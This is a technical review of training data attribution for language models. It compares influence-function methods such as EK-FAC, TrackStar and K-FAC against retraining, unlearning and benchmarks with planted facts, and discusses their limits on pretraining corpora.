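The size of a curvature error poorly predicted how much it lowered LDS. After ten training passes, the Gauss–Newton approximation caused hardly any of the curvature error but most of the loss of LDS. This matters for language models because their developers often stop training before convergence, though a tiny digit classifier is very different from a language model. After 1,000 passes, ignoring the links between layers lowered LDS the most. The eigenvalue correction also helped, which supports the 2023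 study's choice of EK-FAC over K-FAC.

Hong and colleagues removed directions with very low curvature from their calculations instead of using damping, and did not test how much this choice affected the results. They also left out convolutional networks and transformers.

Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, refines the EK-FAC estimate using the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which restores the links between layers. They averaged the outputs of retrained models over seeds, which required 1,000 fine-tuning runs for GPT-2 alone. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when scores from several models were averaged. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where EK-FAC requires additional assumptions about convolutions, ASTRA raised the LDS of the averaged scores from 0.25 to 0.6.

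ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200 iterations, far fewer than LiSSA. Stopping LiSSA early, after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$, acts like adding damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 iterations, the extra damping is 0.1, which shrinks the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.001 about a hundredfold.

When Wang and colleagues discarded these flat directions on two image datasets and kept only those of high curvature, the LDS dropped substantially. This weakens the argument behind LoGra that a compression can discard flat directions with little loss. But that argument assumes much stronger damping than the 0.0001 used here, so the argument and this result may both hold in their own settings.

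A better Hessian can more than double the LDS in some cases, but it has not brought the score close to 1, even when predicting average outcomes. Part of the remaining gap comes from noise in the retrained outputs, and part presumably comes from influence functions' reliance on the final weights.

Bayesian influence functions, which do not use the Hessian, predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9 of about two million parameters and repeated the experiment five times. EK-FAC was slightly more accurate on larger sets of training images, within the margin of error, and the Bayesian method was slightly more accurate on smaller ones. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient similarity. On this small network, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster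 for a small set of texts, but Kreer and colleagues did not test its accuracy there because retraining would have taken too much computation.

### The missing test on pretraining

The experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2B, Llama 3.2-1B and the 7-billion-parameter model all started from pretrained weights and changed only the later training. Researchers trained only small networks, mostly image classifiers, from random weights. MAGIC's score of 0.98 therefore applies to fine-tuning data and isn't direct evidence of how well any method predicts the effect of removing documents from a pretraining corpus.

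Influence functions may predict less accurately in pretraining, which takes far more steps than the runs in these tests and usually uses higher learning rates than fine-tuning. More steps and higher learning rates both made AdamW-influence's predictions worse. Pretraining also often stops before convergence, and in Hong and colleagues' small networks, the Gauss–Newton approximation did the most harm before convergence. It is unknown how far these findings extend to large models.

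Repeated information can also hide the effect of training data when only one group is removed at a time. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example with four groups of training data, where a model succeeds only if it has seen at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. Web corpora contain many copies and paraphrases of the same facts, so similar cases are probably common in pretraining.

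Random subsets would seldom reveal that a method fails to predict what happens when every source of a fact is removed. If ten documents state a fact and any one of them is enough to learn it, a random half of the corpus lacks all ten only about once in a thousand draws. Even if measuring LDS on a large pretraining corpus were feasible, a high score would not show that the method can predict the effect of removing all ten.

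## Attribution on pretrained models and their training corpora

Retraining a large language model from scratch to check attribution scores takes too much compute, so researchers who study pretraining data use tests that need less. They train the pretrained model for one more step on a high-scoring document, or apply an unlearning method to a group of such documents. Both tests require access to the documents.

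Fully open models such as OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, let outsiders score texts from the training corpus and repeat another team's calculation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) points out that attribution results hold only if one can confirm that the model trained on the documents in question. Researchers working with a secret corpus have to use substitutes. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of a closed model that relied on substitute datasets, which may have differed from the real ones.

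### Matching text and estimating influence

The simplest way to use an open corpus is to search it. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and others at Ai2 published in 2025, finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them so that anyone can check a match. It can search trillions of tokens within seconds because it uses a text index and computes no gradients.

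But a match does not show that the document affected the answer. Many other documents may contain the same words, and the model may have learned the fact from texts that word it differently. Influence scores directly estimate a document's effect on the model.

### How TrackStar works

TrackStar makes such estimates for an entire pretraining corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on English C4, a public collection of web text. They scored all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, whereas the 2023 Anthropic study had scanned about five billion tokens.

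For each text $z$, TrackStar computes a vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

and the score of a training passage $z_m$ for a query $z_q$ is the cosine similarity of $G(z_m)$ and $G(z_q)$.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(z)$, for all weights except the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). For a training passage, add up the gradients over all its tokens. For a query, use only the tokens of the completion.
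2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt{V}$, where $V$ is the optimizer's running estimate of the average squared gradient for that weight. This keeps weights with habitually large gradients from dominating the score.
3. Multiply by a random matrix $P$, which compresses the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ contains the average products of the compressed gradients and serves as an approximate Hessian. Both texts receive this factor, so their product contains $R^{-1}$, as in the influence formula.
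5. Scale each vector to length 1 and multiply the two together.

In step 4, Chang and colleagues estimate $R$ from a mixture of training passages and queries. Their queries share wording such as "is located in the following country", and when $R$ was estimated from training passages alone, many of the top results resembled the queries only in this wording. Including the queries shrinks the roughly 1,000 directions, out of 65,536, that the queries have in common.

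Step 5 corrects for gradient length. Without it, a long, irrelevant passage might have a gradient of length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a query vector of length 1, for a score of 10. A short, relevant passage with a gradient of length 5 and a similarity of 0.8 would score only 4. After scaling, the relevant passage ranks first.

The compressed gradients for C4 fill 87 terabytes. Longer vectors were still improving results for the largest model when the team reached its computer memory limit.

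### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect the model

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They compared it with BM25, which matches keywords, and Gecko, which compares text embeddings. Neither of these uses the model under study.

They used a separate language model, with error rates of 11–13%, to judge whether the retrieved passages state the fact. They also measured the passages' effect on the model by training the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They called this second measure tail-patching and averaged the result over the top ten passages for each fact.

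The table gives the results for C4. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the top-ranked passage always states the fact. A fact contributes 0.25 to the mean if the first passage that states it is ranked fourth.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
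| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar's passages had 2.5 times the effect on the model. Most of TrackStar's advantage over the plain gradient product came from scaling the vectors to the same length.

Tail-patching favours gradient methods over BM25 because it measures how a gradient step on a passage changes the finished model, which is close to what gradient scores estimate. This advantage does not guarantee a good result, since the plain gradient product also has it and did worst. Tail-patching also tests the effect of adding a passage to a finished model, which is different from leaving it out of pretraining.

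In a second test, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences already labeled with the facts they state. One training step on a sentence that states the relevant fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 points for a sentence chosen by TrackStar. The earlier method TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it searched about 300 candidates for the right sentences, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million. Good results on a small set of candidates are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a whole corpus.

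#### What the influential passages contain

Many of TrackStar's top passages mention only part of the queried fact. For the query about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the first result was a biography of a political scientist also named Alemayehu. It doesn't mention the right person, but it could strengthen an association between the name and Ethiopia, which would help the model guess Addis Ababa. For a query about a Dutch poet's native language, the first result said he was born in Amsterdam. About 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, and such passages could make that answer more likely for any question.

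Other results were noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about comics.

The retrieved passages were less likely to state the fact when it was among the most frequent, with at least 10,000 mentions in C4. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early and that later examples produced only small gradients. If a model already gives the right answer with a probability of 99%, a score computed at the final checkpoint may miss the documents it learned the answer from.

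TrackStar's results became more like those of a search for facts as the models grew and trained for longer. The pattern was similar in the Anthropic study, where influence depended less on shared strings and more on shared meaning in larger models.

The method can also help explain errors. Among 1,592 questions that the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong, 28.5% had a retrieved passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, while the dataset lists comedian. For most of the other errors, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, so those answers were probably guesses based on names and other associations.

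### Procedural knowledge in two company models

Text search suits facts because a single sentence can contain the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and others asked whether mathematical reasoning depends on pretraining documents in the same way. They used EK-FAC influence functions to score five million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on how models with 7 and 35 billion parameters answered factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematical problems.

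Each factual question had its own influential documents, and these often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, a document tended to have a similar influence across questions of the same kind, even though the numbers differed. The most influential documents for these problems seldom contained the answers, even to intermediate steps, but many showed how to do the calculation, with a formula or code. Ruis and others call this procedural knowledge and conclude that the models were applying a general method learned from many examples, not retrieving stored solutions.

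The pattern is plausible, and a text search would probably have missed it. But the study covered fewer than 100 questions and a small part of the corpus, and it did not include retraining the models without the procedural documents. The models belonged to Cohere, which has not published their pretraining corpus, so outsiders cannot repeat the scoring.

### Social and technical reasoning in OLMo 3

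Matlin and colleagues ran TrackStar on OLMo 3 7B, whose corpus is public. The team came from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and other institutions, and used EleutherAI's Bergson library. They wanted to know which kinds of pretraining text support social reasoning and whether the same kinds support technical reasoning. To separate the subject from the type of task, they chose four multiple-choice benchmarks:

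| | Social | Scientific and technical |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA, 10,000 questions about everyday situations | ARC-Challenge, 1,172 science questions |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences, 3,077 questions | MMLU STEM, 3,018 questions |

#### Sorting and sampling the corpus

Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus, contains about 1.26 billion different documents. The team used existing classifiers to sort its web pages and scanned PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They excluded the other sources, including the code and mathematics collections, from the analysis.

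The largest bin has over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so the team took up to 10,000 documents from each. The sample contained 5,678,621 documents and 10.5 billion tokens, about 0.45% of the distinct documents in the corpus. Equal sampling allows comparisons between the average documents of different kinds. It does not show which kinds contributed most in total, because a common kind can have a larger total effect even if each document has little.

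The whole project took about 37,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours. Computing the document gradients used 20,000 of these, classifying the corpus 8,000, and the unlearning experiments 6,000. At the same rate, computing gradients for all 1.26 billion documents would take more than four million GPU-hours.

#### From document scores to bins

The document gradients came from the base model, and the question gradients came from the instruction-tuned version, which handled the test format more reliably. Ruis and others also used this combination, which keeps the focus on pretraining data but does not account for how fine-tuning changed the curvature.

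Matlin and colleagues compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 256 numbers. Quirke and colleagues had used 1,024 in their retraining test, and TrackStar's LDS was still only 0.184. Scores for single documents are therefore probably very noisy, and Matlin and colleagues do not rely on them. When they searched for documents that scored highly on several social and moral benchmarks at once, the top result was a tutorial that the classifier had labelled as adult content.

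They instead averaged the scores within each bin. Averaging over 10,000 documents makes the error about a hundred times smaller if the documents' errors are independent, but it doesn't remove errors that affect a whole type of text. On average, documentation scored positively and news articles negatively on all four benchmarks, which could be a real effect or a bias of the method towards certain kinds of writing. The settings also appear to cut each document off after 1,024 tokens. Documents in many of the documentation bins average about 5,000 words, so the scores for these bins probably reflect little more than the opening pages.

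#### One benchmark stands apart

For each benchmark, the team rescaled the 576 averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and compared the resulting profiles. SocialIQA's profile correlated at only 0.06 with that of MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. The other three resembled one another much more closely. The paper reports their correlations as 0.76 to 0.86 in some places and 0.53 to 0.86 in others, but only the wider range is consistent with 0.52, its summary measure of how far SocialIQA stands apart.

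The most helpful bin for SocialIQA was customer support text about literature, mostly short, chatty questions and answers from book clubs. Matlin and colleagues report its standardised scores as +16.00 for SocialIQA, −1.92 for ARC-Challenge, −5.75 for MMLU STEM and −7.31 for MMLU Social Sciences. A negative score means the gradients point in opposing directions, not that the text is harmful in general.

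The bin with a score of 16 accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, because the squares of the 576 standardised scores must add up to about 576 and $16^2$ is 256. Leaving it out would raise the three correlations to between 0.35 and 0.37. SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but by a smaller margin.

The bin also explains most of literature's apparent importance. Averaged over all 24 formats, literature scores 0.91 higher for SocialIQA than for ARC-Challenge, and about 0.75 of that difference comes from this bin. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and technical subjects contrast more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge, because the largest difference between topics is 0.91 for the reasoning pair and 0.63 for the knowledge pair. Without literature, the largest difference for the reasoning pair is 0.67, so this conclusion depends heavily on one small part of the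 corpus.

The bin holds only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion sorted documents. When the team weighted the bins by their token counts in the full corpus, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from common technical texts and tutorials. The evidence therefore suggests only that an average document of this kind helps more than an average document of another kind, not that OLMo 3 learned most of its social reasoning from book clubs.

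Results on other social benchmarks are mixed. The same bin scored positively on all six of the main additional tests, which include questions about bias, negotiation and other people's beliefs. But for ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what others think and feel, 19 of the 20 highest-scoring bins contained documentation, academic writing, legal notices or structured data, the same types of text that scored highly for technical knowledge. SocialIQA's unusual profile may therefore reflect that benchmark more than social reasoning in general.

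#### The unlearning test

Matlin and colleagues then checked whether the high-scoring documents mattered to the model. They could not retrain OLMo 3 without them, so they used unlearning, which changes a finished model to make it worse at predicting chosen documents. Each update follows the direction

$$\frac{g_{\text{retain}}}{\lVert g_{\text{retain}}\rVert} - \frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\lVert g_{\text{forget}}\rVert},$$

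where $g_{\text{forget}}$ is the gradient on the documents to forget and $g_{\text{retain}}$ the gradient on a sample from other topics. A step against this direction raises the loss on the first group and lowers it on the second. The updates changed only a LoRA adapter, and stopped once the model found the chosen documents as hard to predict as scrambled versions of them. A large drop in general performance would also have stopped them.

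For each of the 24 topics, the team made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark. As a control, they made it forget random documents from the same topic. They repeated both with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of models per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the models lost after forgetting the influential documents than after forgetting the random ones.

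| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is convincing, though modest next to the original model's accuracy of 80.3%. Because the controls came from the same topics, the attribution scores must have picked up something beyond topic. There was little or no effect on the two knowledge benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the random documents did slightly more damage, but forgetting documents barely changed the score in either case, so that benchmark was a weak test.

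The size of the control sets is uncertain. According to the June 2026 version of the paper, they were as large as the influential sets, but the project's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents against 200 influential ones. If the data page is right, the finding for SocialIQA is probably stronger than it looks, since forgetting more documents should normally do more damage.

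Unlearning the 200 documents can damage an ability that never depended on them, because it pushes a finished model away from what those documents have in common with the rest of the corpus. A model trained without them could have learned the same things from millions of other documents. The test is also close to the calculation it is meant to check. A high score means that a document's gradient points in a similar direction to the benchmark's gradient, so unlearning the document should hurt performance on the benchmark. Success shows that the scores describe the finished model reasonably well, but it doesn't show what would have happened in a different pretraining run.

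In some comparisons, influence scores poorly predicted which topics mattered. On the ToMBench questions about hints, social blunders and figurative or indirect speech, making the model forget documents about social life did by far the most damage, but that topic's influence score was only middling. Across all topics, the rank correlation between influence and damage was about zero.

The team also tested whether sorting documents by topic helps to target an ability. They divided the damage to the intended benchmark by the average change on the other three, so a higher ratio means more selective damage. For SocialIQA, the ratio was 8.6 after forgetting the most influential literature documents, 11.6 after forgetting random literature documents, and 14.4 after forgetting the most influential documents from the whole corpus. When the team repeated the experiment with the topic chosen after trial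 runs, topic-based selection did better for SocialIQA and MMLU STEM but not for the other two benchmarks. The bins are useful for describing a corpus, but it is unclear whether they help to choose documents for removal.

#### Two other open models

Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two more models with public corpora and added the results to the August 2026 version of the paper. Comma v0.1 7B was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline-7B was trained on filtered web pages. The selective damage from unlearning appeared in both models, but the map of helpful bins differed by corpus.

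TrackStar can apparently find text that matters to a particular model, but the list of useful text types for OLMo 3 does not carry over to other models. This could be because bins with the same label contain quite different documents in each corpus. Noise in the scores could also explain some of it.

The same researchers carried out all three studies, so there is no independent replication yet. One should be feasible, because HCAI-Lab has published the document scores, the gradient index, the lists of sampled documents and the models after unlearning. For example, someone who doubts the role of the literature bin could recompute the profiles without that bin, and would not have to repeat the 20,000 GPU-hours of gradient computation.

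### Tracing parts of a model in Pythia

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions on the Pythia models to trace individual components inside the network, rather than answers to questions, to training examples. It mainly studies induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and "A" comes up again, they make "B" more likely. Highly influential examples often had a repetitive structure, as in LaTeX or XML code.

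The researchers then removed or added a small share of the most influential training examples, which altered how the heads developed. The same changes to random examples had no clear effect. The model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt changed along with the heads. This is more direct evidence than unlearning provides, because the change takes place during training, while the component is forming. The experiment was feasible because Pythia's developers had published the data order and many intermediate checkpoints, and because the smaller Pythia models take relatively little compute to train.

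## Tests in which the relevant training text is known

Researchers who control which training documents contain a fact or grammatical pattern can check whether the documents that influence functions score highest are among them. In the strictest version of this test, they also train a second model without the documents that contain the fact or pattern. If the second model doesn't learn it, the first probably needed those documents.

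### Grammar and facts in small pretrained models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the first systematic test of this kind on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models with 125 or 356 million parameters from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each property, they proceeded as follows:

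1. Find the sentences that have the property and remove them from the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, starting from the same initial weights.
3. Test both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the property. Keep the pairs for which the full model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model does not.
4. Score five million training sentences for their influence on each member of a pair, subtract the two scores, and rank the sentences by the difference.
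5. Count how many of the top ten have the property.

The subtraction in step 4 cancels influence on what the two sentences share. For example, a training sentence about injuries should affect "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally.

The table shows the four grammatical patterns and the accuracy of the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing gives 50%.

| Pattern | Correct / incorrect | Full corpus | Filtered corpus | Pairs kept |
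|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Negative polarity items (words that need a context such as negation) | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Wh-islands (limits on separating a question word from its noun) | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |

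The tests of factual knowledge used relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Few of these relations had enough supporting text in Common Corpus, so the researchers also trained models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and for entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one.

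#### What the top ten contained

The next table gives the percentage of top-ten sentences that had the property. All three methods used gradients compressed to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix and scaled to the same length.

| Pattern | Gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Wh-islands | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
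| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, no method exceeded 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. Both figures are still far above chance, because only a tiny fraction of the five million sentences state any given fact.

The wh-island result is probably better than it looks, because the filter found only 62% of the genuine examples in a hand-checked sample. A method that picked genuine examples at random would therefore score about 62%. The reflexive result depends on how one compares probabilities. "Himself" is two tokens in these models and the other reflexives are one, which affects which pairs pass step 3. When Sindlinger and colleagues corrected for length, K-FAC's score for reflexives rose to 46.2%. Its score for negative polarity items fell to 27.5%, but only eight pairs remained. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

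Someone investigating a real output usually can't subtract the influence on a matching incorrect sentence, because they don't have one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but much worse results for reflexives and negative polarity items.

#### Why K-FAC was the most consistent

K-FAC came first on all four grammatical patterns and finished close behind TrackStar on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues link these results to the smaller curvature errors of K-FAC and EK-FAC and to EK-FAC's lead over TrackStar in retraining tests. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction made almost no difference here, raising the average from 55.9% to 56.1% in a smaller test.

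TrackStar's results may also be uneven because it shrinks the directions that the queries have in common. This helps when factual queries share a template, but wh-questions may share the construction that the search should find. On wh-questions, TrackStar did less than half as well as plain cosine similarity, which doesn't shrink shared directions.

#### The comparison with BM25

Keyword search with BM25 scored 100% at finding reflexives, which follows almost automatically from the set-up. The example pair differs only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting the two BM25 scores leaves a search for "himself", and the researchers had defined the target sentences as those containing a reflexive pronoun.

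BM25 also matched the best influence method on wh-islands. This is odd because BM25 ignores word order and the two example questions contain the same words, so their scores should cancel. The result may depend on how the software orders ties.

On the other properties, BM25 did worse than the best influence method. For negative polarity items, the example pair differs in the word "not", so the subtraction favours any sentence with "not" over sentences with "anymore". For facts, the subtraction leaves only the answer, such as "France" rather than "Germany", so BM25 ranks every mention of France highly. BM25 did considerably better on facts without the subtraction.

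#### Partly relevant sentences

Most of the high-scoring sentences that lacked a grammatical pattern were still related to it. For reflexives, the top ten included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which has a matching pronoun but no reflexive. For negative polarity items, some sentences had only the negation or only the polarity item. These partial matches are weaker evidence than full matches, because a loose category such as "contains a negation" also fits many randomly chosen sentences.

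Most of the full matches used the same word as the query. At 5.6 billion tokens, only 3.5% of the full matches for reflexives contained a different reflexive, compared with 17.4% for negative polarity items. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect particular words rather than an abstract rule, at least in models this small.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. TrackStar uses the same scaling to keep long, irrelevant passages out of its top results, so correcting for long texts seems to cause errors with short ones.

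### Benchmarks with altered or invented facts

Fine-tuning is a way to control the source of a fact with less computation. For the factual part of their DATE-LM benchmark, Jiao and colleagues replaced the answers in some training examples, so that one might state that an Italian cheese was created in Canada. After fine-tuning, the model might answer "Canada" to a new question about where an Italian person died. The relevant training examples are those with the same swap. They share little wording with the question, and correct statements about Canada act as distractors.

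The swap reversed the methods' ranking on FTRACE, an older dataset in which the relevant texts resemble the questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Recall is the share of relevant examples found in the top 50. The other columns, where lower is better, show how often the model still gave the fact or the swapped answer after the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained.

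| Method | FTRACE: recall | FTRACE: fact remains | Swapped facts: recall | Swapped facts: swapped answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 37.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 25.7% | – | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% | 49.1% | 23.0% |

On FTRACE, LESS found hardly any of the sentences that state the facts, yet removing its top results weakened the model's knowledge more than removing BM25's did. The same happened with both smaller models. On the swapped facts, gradient cosine and representation similarity had nearly the same recall, but removing their top examples had very different effects. So, as on C4, the text that states a fact can differ from the text that affects the model. But the retraining comparison had no run with random examples removed, so part of each drop could be ordinary variation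 between runs.

DATE-LM also tests whether a method can find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Adding safe refusals of similar requests to the data lowered LESS's average detection score on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.63 to 0.37 (1 is perfect), while the best safety classifier's score barely changed. On Pythia-1B, the gradient methods scored about 1 on one set of unsafe examples when the queries were reference answers, but only 0.002 to 0.007, no better than chance, when the queries were the model's own unsafe answers. This second result is more worrying because attribution is usually meant to trace a model's own output.

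Another advantage of invented facts is that they cannot have been learned in pretraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces CATT, a benchmark of models fine-tuned on fictitious knowledge. Attribution became less accurate when several documents repeated a fact or when the data included distractors. Much of the problem came from averaging scores over a whole document, because the evidence was in a few tokens and the rest added noise. Using only the highest token scores raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for several methods. This helps find the source of a fact, but it departs from the influence formula, in which removing a document removes the effect of all its tokens.

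FakeWiki uses invented facts to test whether attribution still works when the question and the source share few words. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued the pretraining of nine models on 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Some variants give the same facts in different words. Others, called anti-documents, keep the topic, names and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the question. The questions also come in disguised forms, for example inside a role-play or among unrelated text.

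On FakeWiki, the best of eleven text-retrieval methods put a correct source in the top ten for 55.7% of plain questions but only 12.0% of indirect ones. A ranker trained on labelled examples reached 77.2% on plain questions and 17.7% on indirect ones. FakeWiki therefore makes shared wording less helpful for finding sources, though it still helps somewhat. The published comparison doesn't include influence functions, so it shows where text search fails but not whether gradient-based methods would do better.

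### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. Methods generally resembled others in their own family and had little in common with the rest. How one method ranked two documents was a poor predictor of how a method from another family would rank them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and only pairings of word-based and embedding-based methods gave correct predictions more than 65% of the time. The pattern was similar across all seven models.

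A reading of the nearest neighbours of selected examples also showed that BM25 often grouped texts because they shared instruction templates. The gradient, internal-state and embedding methods sometimes grouped refusals with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff. These texts differ in topic but have a similar role in a conversation.

They used DataInf's approximation of the Hessian, so the low correlation they found between Hessian-based scores and gradient similarities does not apply to EK-FAC. But even methods that compute nearly the same scores can disagree. In a small test by Sindlinger and colleagues, scores from K-FAC and EK-FAC with compressed gradients had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the 2023 study's query batching. The share of target sentences in the top ten was still within six points of the best version's. Methods can therefore find about equally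 relevant sentences while disagreeing about most of the ranking, and agreement between two methods does not show that either is right.

### Two readings of a miss

When a high-scoring sentence lacks the property, the method may have failed, or the model may have learned the property partly from indirect evidence. In the second case, the score is correct and the label marking the sentence as irrelevant is wrong.

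The comparison of methods shows that some misses are failures of the method. All three methods scored the same models, so indirect evidence cannot explain why gradient cosine found 12% target sentences for reflexives while K-FAC found 30%. The gain from using only the top token scores in CATT and the fragments with a lone place name also suggest this.

Other results suggest that models can learn from indirect evidence. Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model got right, the filtered model also got 398 (60%) right, although its training text contained no sentence that the filter recognised as mentioning both entities. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which models learned grammatical patterns after researchers had filtered out the direct examples. But a third study, in which researchers inserted made-up words into the training text, found that models learned from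 direct examples and not from indirect ones.

Step 3 of the experiment kept only queries that the filtered model fails, which was meant to exclude indirect learning but does so only in part. A model that has never seen "himself" cannot use it correctly, but the full model could still have learned from "his knee" that "boy" takes masculine pronouns, so both kinds of sentence may be necessary. For facts, the removed text included some sentences that mention only one entity, yet these count as misses.

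Random differences between the two models could explain further misses. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts that the full model had got right, but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing some names made the multiple-choice questions easier. The two models also saw their data in different orders. If that caused most of the gains, it probably caused a similar number of the losses, and those losses would be weak evidence about the effect of the removed text. For every 100 queries lost, the filtered models gained about 1 for existential "there", 3 for negative polarity items, 26 for wh-islands, 29 for reflexives and 60 for facts. The share of target sentences in the top ten falls in almost the same order.

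Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Remove the misses.** Retrain without the high-scoring sentences that lack the property, and compare the result with removing random sentences of similar length and topic. If the model loses the ability only in the first case, the scores were right. The FTRACE result for LESS is the closest existing evidence, and it favours indirect learning.
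- **Repeat the training with other seeds.** Keep only the queries that full models regularly get right and filtered models regularly get wrong. If the share of target sentences rises sharply, many of the misses came from unsuitable queries.
- **Plant both kinds of evidence.** Give some made-up words direct examples, others only indirect ones, and others both. If the model learns a word from direct examples alone and the top results are still unrelated, the method has failed.
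- **Calculate the influence exactly.** MAGIC is affordable for a few queries on a model trained on only 68 million tokens. If its top results also include sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", the approximation in K-FAC did not put them there.

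## Changing the training data on the basis of influence scores

If influence scores identify the text that causes a behaviour, retraining without that text should change the behaviour more than retraining without the same amount of random text. LESS and online selection with AdamW-influence used scores to choose helpful data, and the OLMo 3 team used them to choose what a finished model should unlearn. Other researchers have removed or penalised high-scoring text and retrained to weaken an unwanted behaviour. Some got large effects, but simpler ways of choosing the text often worked about as well.

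### Removing documents and penalising tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models less toxic, first by removing whole documents from the training data. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and used toxic completions from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset as queries. They averaged the query gradients, scored every document with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch.

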